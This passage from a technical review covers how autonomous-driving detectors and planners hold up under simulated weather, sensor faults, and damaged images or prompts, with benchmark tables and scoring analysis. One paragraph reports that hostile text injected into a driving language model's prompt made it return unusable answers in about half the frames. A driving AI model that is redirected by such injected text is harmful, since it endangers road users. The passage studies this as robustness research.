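Simulated weather lowered detection scores much less on nuScenes-C than on KITTI-C. In snow, the LiDAR detector SECOND fell from 81.6 to 52.3 on KITTI-C, while CenterPoint lost less than 6% of its score on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes had already learned from its rainy recordings. However, the two benchmarks also simulate snow differently. KITTI-C uses LISA, which weakens every point according to its distance, while nuScenes-C uses Hahner and colleagues' method, which simulates individual flakes. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the snow simulation.

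Later benchmarks also found that damage to the LiDAR greatly reduced detection scores. In the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, reducing the LiDAR from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4 left the five detectors with an average of 69% of their clean NDS, while darkening the images left them with 96%. In MSC-Bench, the most harmful single corruption, "cross sensor", also removes beams. It left the six detectors with 45% on average, compared with 76% in fog and 75% in snow.

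Robustness also depends on the sensor that recorded the training data. Kong and colleagues found that detectors trained on 64-beam scans coped worse with motion blur and snow than those trained on the sparser nuScenes scans. They suspect that detectors trained on sparse data learn to tolerate local noise but are vulnerable when points disappear across the whole scan.

Detectors designed for speed may also be less robust to corruption. On all three Robo3D detection datasets, PointPillars, which divides space into vertical columns to save computation, had the highest corruption error of the detectors tested. Dong and colleagues likewise found that PointPillars and 3DSSD, both designed for efficiency, lost the largest shares of their scores among LiDAR detectors on KITTI-C.

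### When a second sensor helps or hurts

A clear camera image can compensate for noisy LiDAR data, but not in every detector. In KITTI-C, random errors in the positions of LiDAR points lowered the average precision of PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, from 84.4 to 65.1. Focals Conv and EPNet both use a camera as well. Focals Conv's score fell only from 85.9 to 82.1, but EPNet's fell from 82.7 to 60.9.

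Simulated weather on KITTI-C reversed the ranking of PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, and Focals Conv, which also uses camera images. PV-RCNN scored 79.5 in fog and 52.4 in snow, compared with 44.6 and 34.8 for Focals Conv. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the weather corrupting both the images and the point clouds. When they added noise to both at once, Focals Conv again did worse than the LiDAR-only detectors.

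The fog result may exaggerate the harm from the camera. Dong and colleagues simulated LiDAR weather with physical models but camera weather with image effects from ImageNet-C, so the fog may not match between the two sensors. On nuScenes-C, TransFusion and BEVFusion stayed ahead of CenterPoint in both fog and snow, but FUTR3D, a third detector combining both sensors, fell behind CenterPoint in snow.

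A detector's lead on undamaged data can disappear as the damage increases. In weather tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 66.9 and CenterPoint 56.3 on undamaged data, but at the fourth of five snow levels, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and CenterPoint 11.9.

Adding a second sensor also creates new ways to fail, because its data can be misaligned or late. Misalignment halved Focals Conv's score on KITTI-C, to 43.0. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion lost less than 0.1 points to a corruption with the same name, but it lost 30% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt, where the misalignment reaches 3 degrees. It is therefore hard to judge a detector's robustness to misalignment without knowing the angle.

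Hao and colleagues tested camera and LiDAR faults together. On average, the six detectors kept 45% of their NDS with fewer LiDAR beams, and 38% when two to five of the six cameras had also crashed. With LiDAR crosstalk, they kept 61% when all the cameras worked and 52% when some had crashed.

There are reasons to doubt these camera figures. Three benchmarks removed images from the same detector designs, with very different results:

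| Work | Images removed | BEVFusion: NDS kept | TransFusion: NDS kept | CMT: NDS kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | 20%, 40% or 60%, at random | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Hao and colleagues | 2, 4 or 5 of 6 cameras | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 6 cameras | 88% | 95% | 93% |

Losing all six cameras should lower the score at least as much as losing two to five of them. One possible reason it did not is that the programs put different data in place of the missing images. BEVFusion's results in MSC-Bench are also inconsistent. It kept 30.25% of its score with fewer LiDAR beams, and exactly 30.25% when either camera fault was added. If the cameras supplied a third of its score, losing them should have changed the result, so the images may have had no effect in those runs.

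### Why losing the LiDAR costs more

Yu and colleagues found that detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras relied heavily on the LiDAR and gained only a little from the cameras. Many designs use LiDAR to locate objects and images only to refine the result. TransFusion, for example, takes its candidate positions, called object queries, from the point cloud alone and then looks up the matching parts of the images. If the point cloud is empty, the detector has no useful candidates to look up, even if a pedestrian is clearly visible in the front camera. Beemelmanns and colleagues give this as the reason TransFusion is especially sensitive to corrupted LiDAR data.

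Zhang and colleagues tested TransFusion on nuScenes-R. Its mAP fell from 66.8 to 61.1 when all six cameras failed, and to 0.1 when the LiDAR failed.

BEVFusion's score also dropped to zero, although it does not take its candidates from the LiDAR. It turns each sensor's data into a grid of features seen from above, stacks the two grids and passes them to a shared network. Zhang and colleagues argue that during training such a network learns to depend on the LiDAR, which gives more precise positions, and makes little use of the camera. An empty LiDAR grid then makes the combined input unlike anything the network was trained on. The images still contain plenty of information, since a detector that used only the cameras scored 32.6.

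This also changes how to interpret a high resilience rate under camera faults. TransFusion kept 99% of its NDS when Beemelmanns and colleagues brightened or darkened the images. It may handle bad images well, but it could equally be relying little on images.

The pattern is different for models that map lanes and road edges, because cameras show painted markings clearly. In MSC-Bench, the map builder HIMap kept 38% of its score after camera crashes and 65% with fewer LiDAR beams, while GeMap, another map builder, kept 46% and 89%. Snow was the worst single corruption for all four map builders, which kept 20% to 24% of their scores, compared with 72% to 83% for the object detectors. Hao and colleagues attribute this to snow covering the road and weakening its LiDAR echoes. Deleting LiDAR points from vehicles had little effect on the maps. A benchmark score for one task therefore does not show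 how robust the whole car is, even if its tasks use the same sensors.

### Training with sensors removed

Developers can prepare a detector for sensor loss by withholding one sensor's data during part of its training, a method called modality dropout or sensor dropout. Zhang and colleagues give the detector both camera and LiDAR data in 50% of the training samples, only camera data in 25% and only LiDAR data in 25%. The correct bounding boxes stay the same, so the detector has to learn to find objects with whatever data remains.

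Dropout alone raised BEVFusion's score without LiDAR from 0 to only 12.1, and lowered its score on undamaged data from 66.9 to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined dropout with Grace-BEV, a new design that can be added to existing detectors. The main change is a second camera pathway that needs no LiDAR data. A small network controls how the two camera pathways are mixed, based on the LiDAR features, and another component adjusts how the result is combined with those features.

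Training has three phases. First, the camera pathway learns to work alone, starting from an existing camera detector. Next, the network learns to combine the pathways while the detector's main parts stay fixed. Finally, everything trains together. Dropout applies in the last two phases. Without the first phase, the detector scored only 2.1 when the LiDAR failed.

These are the mAP scores on nuScenes-R. CMT and MEFormer are earlier designs, and CMT's developers also trained it with missing sensors.

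| Detector | Undamaged | No cameras | No LiDAR | LiDAR view limited to the front | 4 LiDAR beams | Half the objects without LiDAR points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 34.3 |
| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 22.5 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 52.4 | 64.8 |
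| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

With Grace-BEV, the score without LiDAR is almost the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6. Grace-BEV restores what the cameras can do alone but does not replace the missing depth information. MEFormer does better in all the LiDAR tests. The advantage of Grace-BEV is that it adds only 1.2 million parameters to BEVFusion's 40.8 million and about 0.05 milliseconds to the processing time per frame.

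A detector can keep working after losing a sensor without detecting the loss. Grace-BEV's average weight for the LiDAR-guided camera pathway fell from 0.81 on undamaged data to 0.49 without LiDAR, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this weight does not measure the sensor's reliability. A car would still need a separate monitor to detect the failure and make the car slow down.

### Faults that were missing from training

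Dropout training hides a whole sensor, so it did not include the faults tested in the last three columns of the table. BEVFusion with plain dropout did worse than ordinary BEVFusion on all three. Grace-BEV did better on all three, and its mAP was also 1.0 to 7.0 points higher than the matching ordinary detector's in every simulated weather test. Part of this gain could come from the new design and extra training, because the score on undamaged data also rose. Even with the improvement, BEVFusion scored only 2.5 in the heaviest snow.

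Training with one sensor missing gave little protection against losing the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Grace-BEV with the cameras sometimes missing but the LiDAR always present. It scored 5.2 when the LiDAR failed. A version trained to handle only missing LiDAR scored 34.8 when the cameras failed, well below the 56.2 of ordinary BEVFusion.

CMT had the best average resilience in both MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench, including in fog and snow. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that its training with missing sensors helps, but they also credit the way it keeps data from the two sensors separate. CMT also uses larger images than the other detectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

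Kong and colleagues tried to prepare a LiDAR segmentation model for unknown damage by deleting points at random during training and teaching the model to give similar answers for the full and thinned scans. They did not imitate any of their eight test corruptions, because real damage is hard to predict, so their experiment is a cleaner test of unfamiliar damage than most. The model's average resilience rate rose from 84.2% to 85.6%, and that of a stronger version rose from 86.8% to 89.7%. These gains are modest, and the score on undamaged data hardly changed. Dong and colleagues tried several ways of varying the training data and found that they hardly improved robustness to the corruptions.

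### Visual foundation models

A visual foundation model is a large model, trained on a broad collection of images, that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images. SAM was trained on 11 million images with more than a billion outlines. The shapes and edges it learned might help a detector recognise a car whose outline is blurred by rain.

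Their detector, RoboDistill, combines SAM's image features with LiDAR data. It also uses the image network as a "teacher" whose predictions guide the training of the LiDAR network. The nuScenes version builds on TransFusion. These are its mAP scores on nuScenes-C:

| Corruption | TransFusion | RoboDistill, both sensors | RoboDistill, LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 70.5 | 65.1 |
| Fog | 53.7 | 68.0 | 63.9 |
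| Strong sunlight | 55.1 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| Part of the LiDAR's view lost | 24.6 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Motion compensation error | 9.0 | 48.3 | 50.2 |

RoboDistill's fog score is only 2.5 points below its score on undamaged data. However, Song and colleagues trained its image network to restore pictures damaged by the benchmark's own corruptions, at all five severity levels. On KITTI-C, this step raised the score in rain from 56.8 to 86.8, and in snow from 58.0 to 85.5. Most of the improvement in bad weather therefore came from training on the same kinds of corruption as the test, rather than from SAM's general pretraining. To measure how well the method handles an unfamiliar fault, a tester could leave one corruption out of the training and use it only in the test.

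When part of the LiDAR's view disappeared, the version of RoboDistill with cameras scored no better than the LiDAR-only version, even though the cameras still covered the missing directions. The largest version processes only three frames a second on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. A smaller version reaches 5.8 frames a second with similar scores.

### What an average score hides

On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion has an average mAP of 61.0 under corruption, or 89% of its clean score. Of the 27 corruptions, 18 lower its mAP by less than 5 points each. Motion compensation error and the loss of part of the LiDAR's view each lower it by about 41 points, but together they have only 2/27 of the weight in the average.

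The benchmark gives every corruption equal weight, so a kind of problem counts for more if the designers included more versions of it. Eight of the 27 corruptions change individual objects, and four simulate weather. In MSC-Bench, three of the 16 corruptions remove LiDAR beams, one on its own and two in combination with a camera fault. Hao and colleagues include beam removal mainly to represent different LiDAR models, so a car with a healthy 32-beam LiDAR might never experience it.

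Weighting the corruptions differently can change how detectors compare. On nuScenes-C, TransFusion leads FUTR3D by about two points when all 27 corruptions count equally, but by 0.9 points when the five corruption groups count equally. With motion compensation errors alone, FUTR3D scores 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0.

Averaging over severity levels causes a similar problem. In the snow tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 59.4, 48.8, 28.1, 7.0 and 0.5 at the five levels. The average, 28.8, would understate its performance in a city with occasional light snow and greatly overstate it in a blizzard.

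Weighting the corruptions by how often they occur would be more realistic, but it would still leave out how dangerous they are. Suppose that in 10,000 hours of driving, a car spends 500 hours in rain and one hour with part of its LiDAR view missing. BEVFusion scores 66.1 in the simulated rain and 27.2 with the missing view. The equal average is 46.7, while an average weighted by time is about 66, as if the fault did not exist. A measure of risk needs both the time *f* spent in each condition *c* and the rate of harm *h* in that condition:

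$$\text{expected collisions} = \sum_c f_c\,h_c$$

If the collision rate *h* were one per million hours in the rain and one per thousand hours with the missing view, the 500 hours of rain would contribute 0.0005 expected collisions and the single hour with the fault would contribute 0.001, or two thirds of the total. Detection scores cannot provide *h*, because they count a missed pedestrian in the car's path the same as a missed one standing safely on the pavement.

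### Searching for likely failures

A fixed list of corruptions can also miss failures that depend on timing. Song and colleagues included a test in which the type and severity of corruption change during a recording. On nuScenes, RoboDistill scored 68.8 in this test, and the unmodified baseline detector scored 60.0. However, the test does not search for the sequence of changes that would harm detection most.

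Adaptive stress testing does look for it. The method searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance in frame *t* and *p*(*x*ₜ) its assumed probability, and the disturbances are independent, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the system failing}$$

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues applied this idea to LiDAR software on nuScenes recordings. They disturbed the point clouds with a physical weather model and looked for failures in tracking objects and predicting their paths. Their search used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and error. The program received a higher reward for likelier disturbances and a penalty if the LiDAR software never failed. It found failures that were more probable and involved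 smaller disturbances than those found by simpler search methods.

An invented example shows why the order of missed detections matters. Suppose light rain hides a cyclist from the LiDAR in 10% of frames, independently, and the tracking software drops the cyclist after three misses in a row. Three consecutive misses would occur in about 0.7% of ten-frame recordings, so random testing would need about 140 recordings on average to find one case. A search can learn to place the three misses together. A detection score would barely reflect the problem, because the cyclist is still visible in 90% of frames overall.

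The search results depend on the assumed probabilities. If the weather model overestimates the chance of three bad frames in a row in rain, the search will find failures that seldom happen on the road. The search also finds examples of failure without measuring how often the system fails overall, so it cannot supply the frequencies missing from a benchmark average.

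## Trajectory planning on corrupted recordings

Planning tests come closer to measuring danger than detection tests do, because they score the path the car would take. Most use recordings from nuScenes or NAVSIM, a dataset that leaves out easy driving such as waiting or cruising at a constant speed. Some planners can score well on such recordings while making little use of their cameras. A small drop in score on damaged images may therefore mean only that the planner barely used them, as with the detectors that relied mainly on LiDAR.

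### Path error and collision rate

Path error, also called L2, is the distance between the planned position of the car and the position the human driver actually reached. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position after *t* seconds and $p_t$ the recorded one, tests on nuScenes commonly report the average at one, two and three seconds:

$$\text{L2} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

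The planning error measures how closely a plan matches what one human driver did, not how safe the plan is. A plan that passes a parked lorry half a metre farther away than the driver did has the same error as one that passes half a metre closer and scrapes it.

The collision rate is the share of plans in which the car would overlap another road user. The test moves other road users along their recorded paths, so they never brake or swerve to avoid the car. Over three seconds on nuScenes, the rate is usually well below 1%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points on the validation set corresponds to only about six frames.

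The collision rate also depends on the length of the plan and on details that papers may leave out. *GWMDriveVLA* reports a re-run of OpenDriveVLA, a planner tested on nuScenes, using the developers' released model. The path error matched the published 0.35 metres, but the collision rate was 0.12% instead of 0.09%. The original paper does not specify which road users it counted. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on both nuScenes and nuScenes-C, looking up to six seconds ahead. Collision rates on nuScenes-C from two papers are comparable only if both use the same plan length, road users and version of the dataset.

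### Good scores without a camera

A car's current motion is often enough to predict its path for the next few seconds. If a driver brakes gently, at 0.2 metres per second squared, a program that assumes a constant speed is wrong by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.47 metres. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.66 metres for UniAD, a well-known planner that uses six cameras.

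*GWMDriveVLA* cites two studies that exposed this problem. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that a small network given only the ego state matched planners that use cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that blanking the cameras barely worsened such planners' results.

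A planner that barely uses its images would look almost perfectly robust in a fog test. Testers can detect this problem by also running the planner on blank images. If its path error is 0.70 metres on clean images, 0.72 in fog and 0.73 on blank images, the fog test barely measures how well it handles foggy images.

The shortcut is less effective for longer plans. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) compared a VLA with a program that continues straight ahead at the current speed. On a different dataset, with plans of 6.4 seconds, the average error was 2.00 metres for the VLA and 6.32 metres for the program.

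### NAVSIM's PDM Score

NAVSIM replaces path error with the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score, which rates a four-second plan on safety, progress and comfort:

$$\text{PDM Score} = 100 \times \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. NC (no at-fault collisions) and DAC (drivable area compliance) multiply the rest of the score, so a crash or a wheel off the road can reduce the score to zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 91.7 out of 100.

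Other road users still follow their recorded paths, but copying the car's current motion no longer guarantees a good score. In *GWMDriveVLA*, training a planner without the ego state lowered its score by only 0.6 points. Replacing every camera image with plain grey lowered the scores of two other planners by 43 to 50 points. But one of the best planners in the study still scored 53 on grey images, against 91 on clean ones. A planner that scores 50 in bad weather may therefore be getting almost nothing useful from its cameras.

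Small changes in a plan can also cause large changes in the score. In one scene, the same planner produced six plans that differed by less than half a metre. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored zero because they left the drivable area. An average loss of two points might mean that every plan became slightly worse, or that about one plan in 45 fell from 91 to zero. The second is more worrying, but both give the same average loss.

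Some papers exploit this variation by generating several plans per scene and using the recorded outcome to pick the best. A real car cannot choose this way because the outcome has not happened yet. Choosing the best of six plans raised the scores of three planners by 0.90 to 1.34 points. The five best earlier planners scored within 0.83 points of each other, so this practice alone could change their order.

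### Nine corruptions on NAVSIM

*GWMDriveVLA* (November 2026) reports NAVSIM corruption results for six of its ten families of VLA. The team tested each planner on 12,146 samples from 136 drives, first clean and then with nine corruptions: blur, dimming, motion blur, JPEG compression, random noise, fog, rain, snow and overexposure. Every planner received the same corrupted versions of its usual images.

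The table shows the PDM Score on clean recordings, the average loss in points for three groups of corruptions, and the score in snow. After learning to imitate human drivers, all the planners except OneVL and the one in the first NoRD row were trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Clean | Loss: blur, dimming | Loss: motion blur, JPEG, noise | Loss: weather, overexposure | Score in snow |
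|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 2.53 | 85.09 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 2.73 | 84.94 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 1.44 | 2.18 | 1.00 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 2.25 | 1.60 | 6.78 | 78.28 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 7.18 | 4.48 | 19.02 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 86.13 |
| NoRD, imitation only | 76.57 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 2.07 | 73.21 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 1.87 | 0.77 | 3.50 | 79.99 |

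AutoVLA lost the most points in every group. Its loss in snow, 32.6 points, is roughly two thirds to three quarters of what it would lose with no view. It uses 12 images (four frames from each of three cameras), and the test damaged all of them. ReCogDrive uses a single front image, so the difference between the two models may come partly from the number of damaged inputs.

To measure how much each corruption changed the ranking, the team compared all 55 pairs among 11 models. In snow, 17 pairs changed order and 38 did not, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of

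$$\tau = \frac{38-17}{55} = 0.38$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked the same on clean and corrupted images, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two rankings. The correlation was lowest in snow. It was 0.60 in rain, 0.64 in fog and at least 0.71 for each of the other six corruptions. It was 0.78 when the team ranked the models by their average over all nine. The clean ranking was therefore a fairly good guide to performance on most kinds of image damage, but a poor one in snow.

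NoRD trained only by imitation had the smallest loss in the table, 0.30 points under motion blur, compression and noise. The grey-image test helps explain this result. The model lost only 18.6 points with no view at all, so it depended less on its cameras than the others did, and damaging the images had less effect. Reinforcement learning raised its clean score by 9 points, but also increased its loss on grey images by 17.7 points and its losses under corruption.

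### Training on damaged images

*GWMDriveVLA* also trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. Its average loss on blur and dimming fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clean images. The benefit hardly extended beyond blur. In one comparison, the average loss on motion blur, compression and noise fell by 0.61 points, almost entirely because the planner did better on motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training.

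Reinforcement learning on clean images then undid part of the gain. It raised the planner's clean score from 86.82 to 91.05 but also increased its loss on blur and dimming from 0.38 to 0.84. On blurred images, the planner made more progress but kept a shorter time gap to other vehicles and caused more collisions. It had learned from the reward to keep moving, and still did so when its view was worse.

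The final planner, DriveBase+, uses a larger language model and adjusts the model's image processing while training on damaged images. It lost only 0.31 points on blur and dimming, and 0.60 on motion blur, compression and noise. In snow it scored 86.02, below both OneVL and Qwen-Drive and less than a point above ReCogDrive-8B.

### The same street in a different style

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy snow, sunset, an old photograph and a toy-like computer simulation. The roads, vehicles and correct paths stay nearly the same. Their benchmark, navdream, uses an extended PDM Score that adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and ignores violations that the human driver also committed.

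They compared three versions of each planner. The standard version trained only on the original images, and the second also trained on five of the styles. The third used DINOv3, a visual foundation model, to process the images. They kept DINOv3 frozen, so training the planner did not change it. The table shows the scores on the original images and on five styles that none of the versions had trained on.

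| Planner | Standard | Trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

The planners reacted in different ways. The standard LTF left the drivable area more often, while GTRS-Dense mainly made less progress.

The frozen model lost less than a point. In a separate test with a smaller version of DINOv3, Wang and colleagues let the planner's training adjust the model. Its score stayed at 86.4 on the original images but was 79.9 on the new styles, compared with 84.5 for the frozen version. Training on clean images seems to make the model depend on details of those images. *GWMDriveVLA* found a similar effect. Adjusting the image processing on clean images increased the loss under heavy blur and dimming by 0.33 points,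 while adjusting it on damaged images reduced that loss by 0.66.

The navdream results apply more to changes in appearance than to lost information. An image generator can draw heavy snow and still leave a distant car clearly visible. Real snow might hide the car, and no image model, frozen or not, can recover a car that is missing from the image.

### Hiding the hazard

Most corruption tests damage the whole image, so they don't separate the effect of lower image quality from the effect of hiding an important object. Guo and Song (2026) separated the two in *Hidden Hazards*. They selected 691 nuScenes scenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was within 35 metres and close to the path the human driver took. They placed simulated glare or dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the opposite side of the image. Moderate dirt covers about a third of the front camera's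 image.

The results for AutoVLA cover 688 of the scenes. A plan counts as a collision if it would hit any of the road users near its path within five seconds:

| Damage | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Dirt on the far side | 16.9% |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% |
| Moderate glare on the far side | 15.7% |
| Fog | 20.2% |
| Rain | 16.6% |

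Damage over the hazard added about four or five collisions per 100 scenes, while the same damage on the far side made no significant difference. Among the plans that collided only when dirt hid the hazard, 92% went farther than the plan made from the clean recording, by 5.4 metres on average. AutoVLA did not slow down when part of its view was missing, but planned as if the road were clear.

The collision rate on clean recordings is high partly because every scene has a hazard ahead and the plans cover five seconds. Collisions within three seconds were rare for every planner, so the usual three-second test on nuScenes would have missed most of this effect.

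Two other planners responded differently when dirt hid the hazard. Impromptu-VLA also planned to travel farther, but none of its three-second plans led to a collision. Qwen-Drive planned to travel about a metre less, and its collision rate did not change significantly. In fog, Qwen-Drive's collision rate rose by 8.7 percentage points, the largest increase in these tests. That result is less certain, because fog made no difference to its collision rate in a later test on 599 other scenes.

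AutoVLA collided less often when it still had recent clear images. Its collision rate was 20.9% when severe glare affected all four of its frames and 16.6% when the glare affected only the newest one. The frames cover 1.5 seconds, so this protection would soon run out if the glare continued. A test that corrupts only the current frame therefore shows how a planner handles the first moment of a sudden sensor loss, but not how it performs two seconds later.

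Guo and Song repeated the dirt test on real night and rain recordings, still using simulated dirt. At night, dirt over the hazard raised AutoVLA's collision rate by 4.4 percentage points and Qwen-Drive's by 9.0, compared with dirt on the far side. Qwen-Drive still planned a slightly shorter path at night, but apparently not short enough to prevent the increase. In the 186 rain scenes, the differences in collision rate were not significant.

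A car may still avoid a collision that appears in its five-second plan because, as Song and colleagues point out, it follows only the first part of a plan before it calculates a new one. If the glare clears after a second, the next plan may stop the car in time, but if dirt stays on the lens, each new plan may contain the same error. An open-loop test cannot show which of these would happen, but closed-loop benchmarks such as Bench2Drive-Robust can.

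### Damaged sensors and damaged instructions

Liao and colleagues tested planners on nuScenes with six kinds of sensor damage and five kinds of damage to the text prompt. For the sensor tests, they averaged the results over three severity levels:

| Planner | Path error: clean | Snow | Motion blur | Collision rate: clean | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.05 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 0.69% | 1.18% |
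| VAD | 0.72 m | 1.11 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.86 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.10 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.49 m | 0.53 m | 0.18% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with LiDAR and radar | 0.39 m | 0.42 m | 0.40 m | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

Collision rates rose the most for UniAD and VAD, which do not use language models. Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners are more robust to sensor damage. However, their version of DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the last two seconds, and their version of OpenEMMA receives five seconds of speed and steering history. These inputs stay correct when the images are damaged. Without a test on blank images, it is hard to tell whether the language models interpret damaged images better or depend more on the car's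 recent motion.

The relative scores can also mislead. UniAD's collision rate with motion blur was nine times its clean rate, while OpenEMMA's fell slightly. But OpenEMMA had the highest collision rate on clean images, and in darkness UniAD still collided less often than OpenEMMA (0.35% versus 0.55%).

Damaged prompts caused some much larger errors. Deleting words from the prompt, to imitate lost data, raised RoboDriveVLM's path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63%. LiDAR and radar did not prevent this, because the planner had lost part of its instructions. Changing individual characters raised DriveVLM's path error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres but had little effect on RoboDriveVLM.

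A language-based planner can also return text that contains no usable path. When hostile text was added to the prompt, RoboDriveVLM gave unusable answers for 2,916 of 5,689 frames. Its path error hardly changed, and its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, because the usual measures leave out frames without a path. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty:

$$\frac{\text{L2}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{L2}_{\text{clean}}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{unusable answers}}{\text{all frames}}\right)$$

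This gives about 1.5 in the example. The penalty is still mild, since it can at most double the result. A planner that always returned a path but with 50% more error would get the same score as one that was otherwise unaffected but failed on half of all frames, where the car would need a backup system.

### Repairing images and adapting the planner

Some methods try to handle corrupted input while the system is in use, without collecting new labelled data. One approach changes the image before the planner receives it. Guo and Song store the last clear frame from each camera and compare new frames with it. If part of the new frame has become saturated or lost its texture, their program fills that part from the stored frame. If more than a quarter of the image is affected, the program uses the whole stored frame.

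On the 599 other scenes, with dirt over the hazard, a version that also removes haze reduced AutoVLA's collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5% and Qwen-Drive's from 13.4% to 7.3%. Its effect on clean images was not significant.

The repair deliberately gives the planner a frozen image, which in these tests is two seconds old. As with late data, the error grows with speed. The median speed in the original 691 scenes was only 1.9 metres a second. At that speed, the car moves less than 4 metres in two seconds. A pedestrian who steps out after the camera is blocked would also be missing from the stored image.

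Liao and colleagues use test-time adaptation to change the planner itself, training RoboDriveVLM on 32 samples of the damaged data without the correct paths. For each sample, the model produces one plan from LiDAR, one from the cameras and one from all its sensors. The method selects the plan with the highest probability under the model, then trains the model to produce similar output. If the cameras are dark, for example, a high-probability LiDAR plan can guide the other two.

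With words missing from the prompt, adaptation halved the path error, from 1.35 to 0.67 metres. With hostile text, it reduced the number of unusable answers from 2,916 to 32. In snow, the collision rate fell from 0.17% to 0.13%, a difference of about two frames in 5,689, while the path error rose slightly.

The method assumes that the most confident plan is likely to be the best. This assumption could fail if damage removes a pedestrian from the image, because the model might then be confident in the wrong plan. The model also adapted before the test, on samples with the same type of damage. A car that drives from clear air into fog, then into a tunnel, would have to recognise each change and adapt again.

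### Explanations that change with the path

Some VLAs output their reasoning as text, which could help a monitor detect a bad plan. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested this with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA that produces a short explanation and a 6.4-second path. They applied four levels of noise, two of fog, darkness and overexposure to 1,996 recordings and compared each result with the one from the clean images.

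The average path error rose only from 2.00 metres to 2.30 with the heaviest noise and to 2.09 in heavy fog. The model's explanations were less stable, with at least one word changing in 17% of cases in light fog and in 53% with the heaviest noise. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention.

Paths deviated much more from the clean plan when the explanation changed, by an average of 21.8 metres compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. The formula combines the deviations at all 64 points of the path as the square root of the sum of their squares, so these figures are larger than the car's typical distance from its clean path. Dividing by √64 gives a typical deviation of about 2.7 metres per point with a changed explanation and 0.5 metres with an identical one.

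A changed explanation worked best as a warning of a large path change when the images were only mildly corrupted. With the lightest noise, it caught 79% of the large path changes and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63% and raised false alarms in 27%. The explanation and the path therefore often change together, but a stable explanation is weaker evidence of a stable path when the images are very poor.

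A real car could not use this alarm directly because it has no clean copy of the damaged image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but they have not tested this. They also found that the model's explanations sounded equally certain on clean and damaged images.

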